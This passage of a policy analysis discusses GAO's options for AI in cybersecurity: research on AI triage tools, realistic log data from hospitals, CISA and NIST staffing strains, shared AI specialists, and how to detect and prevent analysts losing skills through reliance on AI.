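GAO's option to expand research on the safe adoption of AI for cybersecurity would help with decisions like these. Researchers could measure how much worse a triage tool performs without names or locations, or how many real attacks it dismisses on a live network. They could also test which explanations help analysts notice the AI's mistakes. GAO's separate options for testing environments and for agent identity systems would support this work.

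The executive order covers only part of it. The order gave OMB 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programs had money for developing advanced AI that detects vulnerabilities. Such projects could improve detection, but they would not necessarily study whether a hospital can use such a tool safely. The order also requires a process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities, but that process is classified, so a hospital choosing a product could not see the results.

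Federal agencies and companies could pay for more research, but researchers also need realistic data. The best data are logs from real organizations, which are full of personal information. A hospital could keep its logs, let researchers run their software on its computers, and release only the totals. This is slower than sharing the logs, and hospitals would have to prepare their data in the same way for the results to be comparable.

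A model can also be replaced before research on it is finished, as happened with the spear-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Findings about people may stay useful longer than scores for a particular product, because analysts change more slowly than models. Funders could ask researchers to publish their test methods early so that others can run the same tests on newer systems.

### Keeping old skills and building new ones

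GAO's two options for the workforce are to sustain skills in current cybersecurity practices and to strengthen AI expertise. GAO's summary does not include the size of the worker shortage or the skills employers lack most.

Federal staffing has been under strain. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026). It was also finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up a new structure for working with industry. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities in its records. He blamed lower "staffing and dollars" for both.

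These changes affect defenders elsewhere. If NIST does not explain how serious a vulnerability is, each hospital has to work it out itself or wait for a supplier to do so. New employees at CISA could help, but training them takes time, and they may not understand AI when they are hired.

The executive order gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal program for recruiting technical staff. This addresses the staffing problem more directly than it addresses GAO's option about AI expertise. A good security specialist may still need to learn why a language model's answers can vary between runs, how prompt injection works and what evidence to require before accepting the model's conclusions.

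Agencies compete for people who know both AI and cybersecurity against companies that can usually pay more. They could train existing staff instead, but courses about particular products go out of date quickly. Small organizations could share an expert. If ten hospitals split the cost of a $200,000-a-year specialist, each would pay $20,000 and get about one day of the specialist's time every two weeks. That is enough to review a contract or plan a test, but the specialist could not help all ten hospitals during a widespread attack.

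The option to sustain current skills matters because manual fallback procedures work only if someone can still carry them out. AI could make those skills harder to maintain. New analysts have traditionally learned by sorting simple alerts, which are the ones employers are most eager to give to AI. An employer that hires fewer beginners because of AI may have nobody to promote to senior roles in a few years.

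There is better evidence that analysts rely on AI too much than that they lose skills by using it. Analysts in Bono's experiment often accepted the AI's verdict when it wrongly cleared an email, but they were following advice during a single session and may have been as skilled as before. The SOC workers whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed also worried about overreliance, but interviews cannot measure a decline in ability.

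Researchers could test for lost skills by having some analysts use AI for six months while a similar group works without it, then giving both groups the same cases without AI. If the groups scored equally at the start and the AI group did worse at the end, AI use would be the likely cause. The test should include unusual attacks, because analysts might lose their skill with difficult cases long before they lose it with routine ones.

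Employers do not need to wait for the result, because regular practice without AI reduces output only slightly. Suppose an analyst works 20 days a month and handles twice as many alerts with AI as without it. If she works without AI on one day each month, her output falls from 20 AI-assisted days' worth to 19.5, a loss of 2.5%. The hospital would also find out whether its manual procedures still work. Keeping the practice day in a busy month is harder, because managers can see the backlog of alerts but may not notice that analysts are losing a skill until the AI fails.
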